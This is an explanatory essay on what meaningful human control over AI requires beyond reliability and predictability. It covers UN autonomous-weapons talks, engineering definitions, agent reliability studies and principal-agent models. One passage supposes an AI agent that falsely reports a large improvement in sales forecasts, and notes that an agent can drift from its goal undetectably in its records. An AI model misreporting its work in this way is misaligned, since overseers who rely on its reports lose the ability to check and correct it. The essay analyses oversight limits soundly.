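# What meaningful human control over AI systems requires beyond reliability and predictability

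## What "meaningful human control" means

People have meaningful human control over an AI system when they can shape what it does for their own reasons and someone is properly responsible for the outcome. The phrase was first used in demands about weapons, but governments, engineers and philosophers now apply it to many kinds of machine that take over decisions people used to make. They disagree about exactly what it requires. Hardly anyone thinks that a person controls a machine merely by sitting beside it. It is less clear whether people control a system just because it does very well on measures that engineers can estimate, such as how often it fails and how well its users can foresee its behaviour.

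### Origin and spread

Richard Moyes and Article 36, the British disarmament group he co-founded, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. These weapons, once launched, select and attack targets with no further human action. Campaigners were starting to call for a ban, and much of the argument was about what machines would be able to do. Article 36 instead asked governments to specify what people must continue to do.

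*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) credits the group with the principle that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and therefore morally responsible for them. In their account, the principle combines three older objections to autonomous weapons. Critics doubted that near-future robots could make the distinctions the laws of war require, such as between combatants and civilians. Some, including the Holy See, held that it is wrong in principle to give a machine power over a human life, however advanced the machine. Many also feared that nobody could be held accountable after a war crime or fatal accident. Better engineering would answer the first objection, but it is much less clear whether it would help with the other two.

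The phrase caught on quickly. In 2015 Stephen Hawking, Steve Wozniak, Elon Musk and more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", and Denmark told other governments that all use of force must remain under such control. Kerstin Vignard, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote, attributed the phrase's appeal to its wording. In her view, "control" is more precise than talk of a "loop" and less passive than "judgment", while "meaningful" draws attention to the quality of the control. But the phrase lacked a theory, so policy-makers and designers could endorse it without knowing which laws or design rules followed from it.

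The same generality helped the idea spread beyond weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant their account to cover self-driving cars as well, and had in mind the driver who died in 2016 when a car in autonomous mode classified a white lorry as a patch of sky. Writers on medicine have since applied the idea to surgical robots and diagnostic software. Lawmakers have adopted a related idea, most prominently in the European Union's AI Act, which includes rules on human oversight of high-risk systems.

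### In, on and off the loop

An older set of terms classifies systems by the human's role. A human is *in the loop* when they take part in each decision, as when a weapon proposes a target but does nothing until an operator approves. A human is *on the loop* when they watch the system act by itself and can override it. A human is *off the loop* when no one can intervene once the system is running.

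These labels describe a formal arrangement, which may not give the human real control. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records an example from Singapore's delegate at the UN weapons talks in September 2026. An air-defence system may have only seconds to respond to an incoming threat, so a human is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully, even if the manual places an officer on the loop.

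Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that meaningful human control captures three ideas that discussions of humans "in the loop" miss. The simplest is that a person can be part of a process without controlling it. They may be able to influence one part of the process but not the parts that matter more morally, or they may have too little information or too few options to steer it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take an example from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in which a person's whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light goes on. Each attack requires that person to press the button, but they make no decisions.

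A deliberate action that makes a real causal difference is not enough for meaningful control either. Suppose a weapon fires only if the operator chooses to press a button. The operator may still be too exhausted or too rushed to respond sensibly, or may not understand what the system can and cannot do. For example, an operator who wrongly believes that the targeting software recognises ambulances would not know to check for them before firing.

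The remaining idea concerns fairness. Some forms of legal liability require little more than a causal link, so an owner may owe compensation for damage they neither intended nor foresaw. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government can always appoint someone to answer for a machine, but if that person lacked the knowledge or the capacity, blaming them is unfair and prosecutors will find the charge hard to prove. Philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap* when a harm seems to call for blame but no one can fairly be blamed.

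Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on these negative points with a positive account of control, which has two conditions they call tracking and tracing. Earlier writers had disagreed about where humans must exercise control. Roorda thought that armed forces could preserve it by following NATO's existing targeting procedures, through proper planning and choice of means. O'Connell and Asaro insisted that a human operator decide on each attack close to the moment it happens. Roorda's view could allow an air-defence battery to engage missiles by itself within limits an officer set that morning, but O'Connell and Asaro's would not.

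### Judgement and performance in official texts

Official documents tend to require human judgement and also set requirements for how well the system works. Judgement here means deciding a case by weighing considerations that no predetermined rule fully lists or ranks. The standard example from the law of war is proportionality, the question of whether the civilian harm an attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

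The United States wrote such a pairing into policy early, in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which was revised in January 2023. Developers must design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate", and American officials have defended the word as flexible because the right level varies with the weapon and the setting. The directive also sets more technical requirements. Testers must establish that the weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions against an adaptive adversary, and designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. The Pentagon's terms were still under discussion in mid-2026, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*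 (Tan, 2026) argued for updating them.

The same pairing ran through the drafts negotiated at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts, the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on these weapons. In 2023 they instructed it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether the instrument would be legally binding. From 2024 the group worked on a rolling text, a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The June 2026 draft also contained a performance clause requiring states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and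 explain the operation of such weapons to a sufficient degree.

*'인간 통제' 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean news weekly 한겨레21, describes a useful distinction between human judgement and human control that Pakistan had offered the group in September 2025. Human judgement covers questions such as whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible steps to reduce it. Human control is the ability to act on the answers: the authority to start an attack, the ability to halt one under way, and real power to change its method or target. Setting limits on how long a weapon may operate, over what area and against which kinds of target also counts as control. A person can have either without the other. For example, a commander may see that an attack has become unlawful but have no means of calling it off, while someone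 who is able to stop an attack may not know when to do so.

Article 36, in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), had welcomed the recognition that both are key to lawful use, and said states were converging on this point. The United States doubted that they agreed so closely. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it complained that states interpret "human control" and related terms differently, and that combining them into one standard only leaves more room for different interpretations. It preferred to spell out what existing law requires and which measures help to carry it out. The last week of the talks showed that it had a point.

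### The report of September 2026

At the group's last meeting, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, delegates kept control and judgement but struck out the performance clause that had been paired with them. None of the four terms appears in the final report, according to 한겨레21. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), regretted that the text fell short of the progress the group had made but thought it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

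Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as explainability and traceability were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham replied that AI and robotics researchers already use them, and offered definitions fitted to weapons. Predictability, for instance, would mean being able to reliably anticipate a system's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan agreed that it was out of reach, but said that nobody was asking for it and that predictability still mattered. Italy defended traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended attacks, because people who understand how a system reaches its results can better spot and correct its biases.

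The same happened to a related prohibition. The June draft would have banned the use of an autonomous weapon whenever its user could not anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law of war requires. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the available information, but does not require the user to foresee the weapon's own effects. The United States thought the clause duplicated another. Austria's delegates were baffled because the paragraph had long been in the text and no delegation had questioned it.

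The objectors complained of vagueness and duplication, but none defended unpredictable weapons, so their objections don't show that governments now think control can do without predictability. When In den Bosch presented the result in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said its risk-reduction measures rested on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood". This requirement keeps part of the performance clause but is much harder to test.

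The words that survived were also disputed. Earlier drafts had "human judgment and control"; the final report has "control and human judgment". The United Nations transcript shows that delegates thought the order mattered a great deal. Israel welcomed the change, saying the old phrase could be read as requiring continuous human control of the weapon in operation, whereas humans may exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. Portugal had insisted that control must be inherently human. The United Kingdom disagreed, calling human mechanisms only one part of the controls that lawful use may require. Because "human" now modifies only "judgment", a limit built into the software can count as control even if no one is supervising the weapon. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but accepted the new one for the sake of consensus.

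The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of war, took a position between these. In its view, the law requires users to control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. To do this, users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. This seems the most helpful formulation to come out of the talks because it shows that performance matters, since users cannot limit effects they cannot foresee.

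It also fits the definition the group adopted. As Aurel Sari explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), paragraph 25 of the report describes a system that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". If these weapons can by definition work without an operator's intervention, and using them lawfully still requires control and human judgement, then control has to include something other than operating them. The report leaves fairly open what else control includes. Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated its understanding that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase of use (United Nations transcript, 4 September).

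### The review conference of November 2026

The report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on Saturday the 21st. Supporters of a treaty wanted a mandate to negotiate one. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) cites a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots that 98 states backed a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers the technology.

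*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night of the conference. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions. By half past three, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

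Very few governments reject human control as such. Russia, which did as much as any state to stop the negotiations, had told the preparatory committee in September that human control is important for ensuring compliance with the law, and that each state should decide what forms and methods of control to use. A principle broad enough for both Austria and Russia to endorse does not yet give engineers or commanders much practical guidance.

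An air-defence system might meet every performance requirement in the June draft and in the Pentagon's directive. It would almost never fail, and it would work only in conditions for which its makers had tested it. The officer who switched it on could foresee what it would do, and investigators could reconstruct what it had done. The old complaint that machines cannot tell a fighter from a civilian would not apply. What would human control add to such a system?

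## What reliability, dependability and predictability measure

Engineers define reliability, dependability and predictability differently, although official texts often list them together as if a system with one would have the others. An air-defence battery might well have all three, but many systems have one without another. Each property depends on something that people have to supply, such as a specification or a view of how much failure is acceptable.

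### Reliability and dependability

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system will do its job without failing, over a stated length of time and in stated conditions. For a lift, that might be a 99.9% chance of running for a month without stopping between floors, in an ordinary office building and with no more than eight people aboard. The figure doesn't apply if twelve people are aboard or the building is on fire.

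Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that the definition presupposes agreement on what counts as a failure, which demands the system will face, and the conditions in which the reliability figure holds. Engineers can settle all three for a lift, but this is much harder for an AI agent, which uses language models and software tools to carry out tasks by itself. An agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way, and it may come across web pages and instructions that its designers did not anticipate.

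Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) set out a widely used vocabulary for computing in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They define reliability as "continuity of correct service" and treat it as one attribute of dependability, alongside availability, safety, integrity and maintainability. For an ambulance dispatch system, availability means being ready when a call comes in, while reliability means working correctly until the ambulance is on its way. A system that crashes for one second every hour is available more than 99.9% of the time, yet it never runs for more than an hour without failing. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and their surroundings. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations, and maintainability is how readily a system can be repaired and modified.

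Avizienis and colleagues define dependability in two ways. The original definition is the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust, so a system that has worked well by luck may not qualify. The alternative is the ability to avoid failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". Engineers can test a system against this second definition, but someone has to decide what is acceptable. Two hospitals could study the same failure records and reach opposite verdicts because one treats sicker patients.

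### How a reliable system can be unsafe

A system can follow its specification perfectly and still cause harm, because the specification may be wrong. Suppose an infusion pump is specified to deliver whatever dose a nurse enters. If a nurse leaves out a decimal point and types 50 instead of 5.0, the pump delivers ten times the intended dose and still counts as reliable, because it met its specification. An unreliable system can also be fairly safe. A car that often fails to start, for example, does little harm while it is parked.

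The engineer Nancy Leveson developed a method of safety analysis suited to such cases. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. Analysts model a machine, its operators and the organisation around them as a single control structure and ask what could take it outside safe limits. In this model, accidents can come from how the parts interact, even if no part breaks. Barrett and colleagues conclude that each AI in a larger system might operate exactly as trained and still lead to hazards. In the pump's case, the hazard arose because someone made a typing error and nobody had written a dose limit.

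Avizienis and colleagues would still count the overdose as a failure. They hold that a service can fail because it breaks its functional specification or because the specification "did not adequately describe the system function". Whether the pump is reliable therefore depends on whether one compares its behaviour with the written specification or with what the hospital wanted. Testers often have only the specification, and a failure rate calculated from it will leave out failures caused by mistakes in the specification itself.

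### Predictability and the observer

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define the predictability of an AI system as the degree to which one can say what it will do. That includes the mistakes it will make. A clock that is always ten minutes slow is unreliable because it never shows the right time. But it is perfectly predictable, and an owner who knows about the fault can work out the time by adding ten minutes.

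A strong chess engine is reliable. It beats human opponents almost every time, so any spectator can predict the result, but neither the opponents nor the engine's programmers foresee its moves. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes these two kinds of predictability. In the broad sense, predictability means knowing the outcome of using a system, and in the narrow sense it means knowing the process by which the system carries out its task.

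The ICRC's own example is the anti-personnel landmine, which is the opposite case to the chess engine. A mine may detonate without fail whenever something above a certain weight presses on it, and few mechanisms are easier to predict. But predicting its effects also requires knowing who will step on it and when, which the soldiers who lay it don't know. That unpredictability had severe consequences for civilians and led governments to agree a ban in 1997. The ICRC finds the same problem in weapons that loiter in the air until they detect a particular type of radar signal and then dive on its source. The user knows how the weapon works, but not which radar it will attack, where, or whether civilians will be nearby.

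Predictability also varies with who is predicting. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes this precise by defining a system's *un*predictability relative to a family of predictors with limited resources, such as data or computing power. One takes the best predictor in the family, has it state the probability of success in each case, and measures how far its forecasts are from what happens. For outcomes that are simply successes or failures, the definition comes down to

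unpredictability = the smallest average of (forecast − outcome)² that any predictor in the family can achieve,

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A score of zero means perfect foresight. If a system succeeds at random in 70% of cases, no predictor can reach zero. The best forecast is 0.7 every time, and the average error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars, each with the same average performance of 62.5%. One car's performance depends on how winding the road is and another's on the fog, so a passenger with a map or a weather report can tell whether to get in. For two more, the passenger needs both. The performance of the last two follows no simple pattern, and a passenger would need a far more complicated model to foresee their failures, if they can be foreseen at all. An overseer who relied on such a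 model could foresee only what it predicted.

By this definition, a car that never arrived would be perfectly predictable, which is why the paper looks for systems that combine predictability with good performance. Predicting what a system will do is also different from understanding it, since someone who has watched a machine for long enough may predict it well without knowing its reasons. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, pairs predictability with understandability, the requirement that AI act for reasons people can understand.

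### What testing can establish

If testers run a system on 1,000 independent cases and see no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%. This is because a system with failure rate p has a (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of 1,000 successes in a row, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is three divided by the number of clean trials. A system with a 0.3% failure rate would still fail about 300 times in 100,000 uses.

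This means that establishing very low failure rates takes a great deal of testing. Rabanser and colleagues note that the target in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Confirming this by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 300,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Aviation standards therefore also require other evidence, including assurance work on the software.

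The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If testers run 100 scenarios ten times each to get 1,000 trials, they may learn little more than they would from 100 trials, and the upper limit could be nearer 3% than 0.3%. They may also miss what Avizienis and colleagues call a dormant fault, a flaw that has not yet caused an error, if no test activates it.

Conditions in real use may also differ from those in the tests. The ICRC stresses that reliability and predictability depend on the task and the environment as well as the design. A robot that functions predictably in one place may become unpredictable in another, or in the same place after conditions change. AI agents themselves also change because developers update them frequently. Rabanser and colleagues warn that each update can alter an agent's reliability in ways that accuracy scores don't capture.

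Average accuracy can mislead even if the tests match real use exactly. Suppose a diagnostic system is right in 99.9% of ordinary cases but in only 55% of cases of a rare condition, which make up 2% of the total. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 99.9% + 0.02 × 55%, or 99.0%. In 100,000 cases it makes about 1,000 mistakes, and about 900 of them are among the 2,000 patients with the rare condition. If the hospital opened a specialist clinic and these patients came to make up 20% of the total, accuracy would drop to about 91% with no change to the system.

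Doctors who know about this weak spot can take over those cases and leave the system the work it does almost perfectly. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions in which people can predict that a system will work, and argues that a system with many weaknesses can be useful if people know where this envelope ends. In the hospital, this works only if staff can recognise the rare cases before the system diagnoses them.

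### How reliable AI agents are

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two existing sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so the Princeton group used only the other 26. On the corrected set, agents' confidence matched their results better, because the faulty keys had marked confident, correct answers as wrong.

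As the classical definition didn't fit agents, the group divided reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures between them.

| Dimension | How the researchers tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times under the same conditions | Low success consistency in all models; agents chose similar actions each time but varied the order |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random | Most models coped well with faults and new formats; sensitivity to wording varied widely |
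| Predictability | Asked agents after each task how confident they were of having succeeded | Recent models' confidence was closer to their average success; on GAIA they got little better at picking out their own failures |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the severity | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

In this table, "predictability" means how well the agent's own confidence tracks its success, whereas the other definitions concern what an observer can foresee. The two parts of the finding also matter differently to users. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its user learns nothing about which results to check.

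The group's measure of consistency scores steady failure as highly as steady success. If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency p, it scores (2p − 1)² on that task. Five successes in five attempts score 1, and so do five failures, because users can learn not to give the agent that task. Three successes in five score only 0.04. Inconsistency matters when a task is repeated, since an agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt has only a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row. Bigger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a problem, so its behaviour varies more from run to run.

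Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability, the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The Princeton group publishes its scores on the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Before correcting its consistency formula, the group gave OpenAI's o1 reliability scores between 0.72 and 0.80 on three sets of tasks, although the model's accuracy on them ranged from 34.7% to 72.3%.

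If reliability means the chance of completing a task correctly, agents have become more reliable as they have become more capable on these benchmarks. But the researchers designed their measures so that better accuracy would not automatically improve the scores. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time on every task gets a consistency score of 0.36, and so does one that succeeds 80% of the time, although the second is four times as likely to do what its user asked and is therefore far more reliable in the classical sense. Agents have improved less at behaving steadily from one run to the next and at telling their failures from their successes, and a person deciding when to check an agent's work needs both.

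Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never failed would be trivially consistent and could be certain of every answer, so perfect accuracy would make these measures redundant. But in *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, they estimate that agents working alone on high-stakes tasks would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of their failures stopped mattering. Confirming the higher figure would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, by the rule of three.

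The study's authors acknowledge that it covers two benchmarks, runs each with a single software set-up, and relies on a language model to judge safety. It also leaves safety out of the overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look good on average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the choice of judge. Small differences between models should therefore count for little. The slow overall improvement is better supported, since it appears across three companies and two years of releases.

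### What the measures take for granted

Rabanser and colleagues warn against treating reliability evaluation as sufficient grounds for deployment. They write that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals at odds with what its user intended. None of their four dimensions measures whether the goals are the right ones, and the older engineering definitions also assume that someone has already chosen the system's function.

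The infusion pump shows why that choice matters. Suppose that after the overdose the manufacturer adds a maximum dose, and the pump enforces it without fail. The limit suits most adults, but one patient has taken strong painkillers for years and needs a higher dose. The pump blocks the dose her doctor prescribes, which is correct under its new specification. Its failure rate would be the same whether the ward's doctors had helped set the limit or only learned of it that evening.

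Dependability is slightly more relevant to who can change the limit, because it includes maintainability. But a system can be easy for its manufacturer to modify and impossible for anyone else to modify. Locking others out may even improve its integrity. When they discuss security, Avizienis and colleagues take "improper" alterations to mean unauthorised ones, so a pump that locks out the ward's doctors can have excellent integrity if the manufacturer never authorised them to change it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* also proposes evaluating "recoverability and governability" in agents that act on the outside world or retain memory, which suggests that engineers find the usual list incomplete.

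The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) describes predictability and reliability as ways of connecting human agency and intent to the consequences of an attack. This description explains why they matter for control, but it doesn't specify whose intent they connect. If the manufacturer of an air-defence battery has set limits that the officer in charge can't change, the battery's behaviour may very reliably reflect the manufacturer's intentions but hardly reflect the officer's.

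## Tasks that need judgement when information is unequal and the future uncertain

A written dose limit would have prevented the infusion pump from overdosing its patient. Other tasks are harder to delegate because nobody can write adequate instructions for them in advance. The person and the system often each have information the other lacks. Economists have studied the same problem between people for fifty years. In one of their models, someone can get excellent results and keep the right to make every decision while making almost none of them.

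### What makes a task one of judgement

Multiplying two thirty-digit numbers is laborious but needs no judgement, because the rules of arithmetic determine the answer and anyone with enough time can check it. Deciding whether an elderly patient can go home after an operation needs considerable judgement. The hospital's checklist covers her temperature and her wound, but not the stairs to her flat or her daughter's upcoming holiday. There is also no rule for weighing the risk of an infection on the ward against the risk of a fall at home.

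The checklist is a specification, and it leaves out part of what the hospital wants. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) call the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification says the *semantic gap*. They attribute this gap to complicated and changing surroundings, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer to the system of decisions that used to rely on human interpretation. Driving in a city involves all of these. New kinds of vehicle appear, and pedestrians may behave differently once they are used to driverless cars, so engineers can't describe the car's surroundings completely.

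Machine learning lets developers give a system examples instead of rules, but they then have to show that what it learned matches what they intended. Burton and colleagues describe a classifier whose estimated probability of a pedestrian falls from 83% in one video frame to 26% in the next, although a person would see no difference. Manufacturers can narrow the gap between intended and learned behaviour by confining cars to well-mapped districts or preventing them from overtaking, but this makes the cars less useful.

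Adding more rules doesn't always help, because there may be no end to the considerations that matter. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) imagines a personal assistant that notices three things at about the same time: a computer system at its user's workplace has raised a critical warning, the family is exchanging many messages about something at school, and the user hasn't moved for hours, which may be bad for their health. The work warning should normally come first, but not if one of the messages says that a child is on the way to hospital. A developer could add a rule for that, but would then need others for a neighbour's child, or for a surgeon whose work warning concerns a patient.

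Judgements are also hard to score when people make them. A magistrate may learn within weeks that releasing a defendant was a mistake, but never learns what a defendant kept in custody would have done outside. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of AI agents as researchers avoid this problem by using narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tried something closer to the real job. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the papers' own authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. Grading the work required people who had already thought hard about the same questions.

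Most jobs combine parts that a machine can check with parts that need judgement. When a coding agent adds a feature to a program, another program can confirm that everything still runs, but deciding whether the feature was worth adding takes judgement.

### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know or can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where they can't. One of his examples of risk is a champagne maker who loses some bottles every year because they burst. Nobody can predict which bottles will burst, but the proportion is steady enough for the maker to treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Whether people will still drink champagne in forty years is uncertain in Knight's sense, because the maker has no series of similar cases from which to work out the chances.

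Some later theorists thought the distinction unnecessary, since one can always infer a person's probabilities from the odds they would accept. The best-known difficulty for this view is Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether they are betting on red or on black. No single estimate of the second urn's mixture justifies both choices, because the first choice implies that fewer than half its balls are red and the second that fewer than half are black.

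Ellsberg's gamblers know that every ball is red or black, but people often face a deeper uncertainty because they haven't thought of all the possibilities. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory did the most to justify inferring probabilities from people's choices, thought it suited "small worlds" where one can list the possibilities in advance.

A hospital faces all of these at once. It may know from its records that 8% of patients like the elderly woman return within a month, which is a risk. It may have no idea how likely the local care agency is to go bankrupt, and last year's planners may not have considered that it could. Failure rates from tests describe risk, and they are a poor guide to situations unlike the ones tested. A system can still attach a number to anything, and a forecast of 70% looks the same on a screen whether it is based on ten thousand similar cases or none.

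### What each side knows

An *information asymmetry* exists when one party to a delegated task has relevant information that the other lacks. With AI, it usually runs in both directions. A system that advises on discharges may draw on every record in the hospital, and it produces its recommendation through billions of calculations that neither the doctor nor the developer can follow. The doctor knows that the patient has promised to look after a grandchild, that she tends to play down her pain, and that another patient badly needs the bed.

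A person may leave something out of the instructions because it seems too obvious to mention. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user presumably doesn't want it to sell counterfeits or cheat suppliers, but hasn't said so. Kolt asks whether such an agent has implied limits, how often it should seek consent, and whether it may delegate work to other agents. The user could answer these questions in advance only if they thought of them.

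Each side could in principle give the other the information it lacks, but the gap tends to persist. Checking an AI's work can take as much work as doing the task, since a lawyer who wants to be sure that an AI has summarised 200 contracts correctly has to read them. The system may also act faster than anyone can read, and an explanation of its reasoning may not match the calculations behind the result.

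A person overseeing an AI agent often has to judge its work mainly from a report that the agent itself wrote. Suppose a supermarket asks an agent to improve its sales forecasts, and the agent reports a large improvement although the forecasts are hardly any better. A manager who has only the report cannot detect this, though an analyst could by comparing the forecasts with actual sales.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that reading such reports more carefully has limits. Suppose two runs of a system leave identical records, but the system kept to its goal in one and drifted from it in the other. Anyone who reads only the record must reach the same verdict on both runs, so at least one verdict will be wrong. Additional readers of the same record would face the same problem.

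Their everyday example is a bibliography, where an invented reference can look just like a real one. A report that Deloitte prepared for the Australian government contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment, which came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media. By early 2026, about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that does not exist. The proof is almost trivial, but people easily miss its practical consequence. If the missing fact lies outside the record, a longer report or a second AI that reviews the first one's report won't help, and someone or something has to look up the judgment.

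### Delegation and real authority

Principal-agent theory studies cases where one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, whose aims and information differ. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) divides the cost of delegation into three parts: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and the loss that remains because the agent's decisions still differ somewhat from those the principal would want. A sensible principal doesn't try to eliminate the remaining loss, because beyond some point another hour of monitoring costs more than it saves.

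Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, analysed a principal who sees the result but not the agent's effort. Results also depend on luck, so a good result doesn't prove good work. He showed that any further signal of what the agent did, however noisy, can improve the contract if it adds information that the result doesn't provide. This supports using logs and spot checks. But Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, draws on later work by Holmström and Milgrom to argue that prudence, fairness and safety margins are hard to measure and therefore hard to write into a contract. An agent strongly rewarded for what the principal can measure will tend to neglect them.

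*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) comes closest to the question of control. It distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may follow the executives, who approve whatever the divisions propose.

In their model, a principal and an agent consider several projects that look alike at first. The principal discovers what they are worth with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth a fraction a of B to her on average. The number a measures how far their aims agree. She accepts the proposal, since it is better than nothing and some of the other projects would be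 very harmful. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her expected payoff, before she subtracts the cost of informing herself, is therefore

payoff = EB + (1 − E)eaB,

and the agent in effect decides in a proportion (1 − E)e of cases.

Suppose a hospital manager approves staffing plans that an AI system draws up, and B = 100. If she studies the situation well enough to judge for herself in 20% of cases, the system finds a good plan in 95%, and a is 0.9, her payoff is 20 + 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 100 = 88.4. The invented figures below compare her with a busier manager who uses a slightly better system.

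| | Manager informed in 20% of cases, system in 95% | Manager informed in 5% of cases, system in 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff when a = 0.9 | 88.4 | 89.6 |
| Payoff when a = 0.5 | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| Share of cases the system decides | 76% | 94% |

When the manager's and the system's aims agree closely, the busier manager gets better results, even though she decides only 5% of cases and the system decides 94%. She keeps her formal authority, since she can still reject any plan. Someone comparing the two hospitals only by their results would prefer hers but wouldn't learn who was in charge. Once a, the level of agreement, falls below about 0.83, the less busy manager gets better results. At 0.5, the busier manager's inattention lowers her hospital's results by six points.

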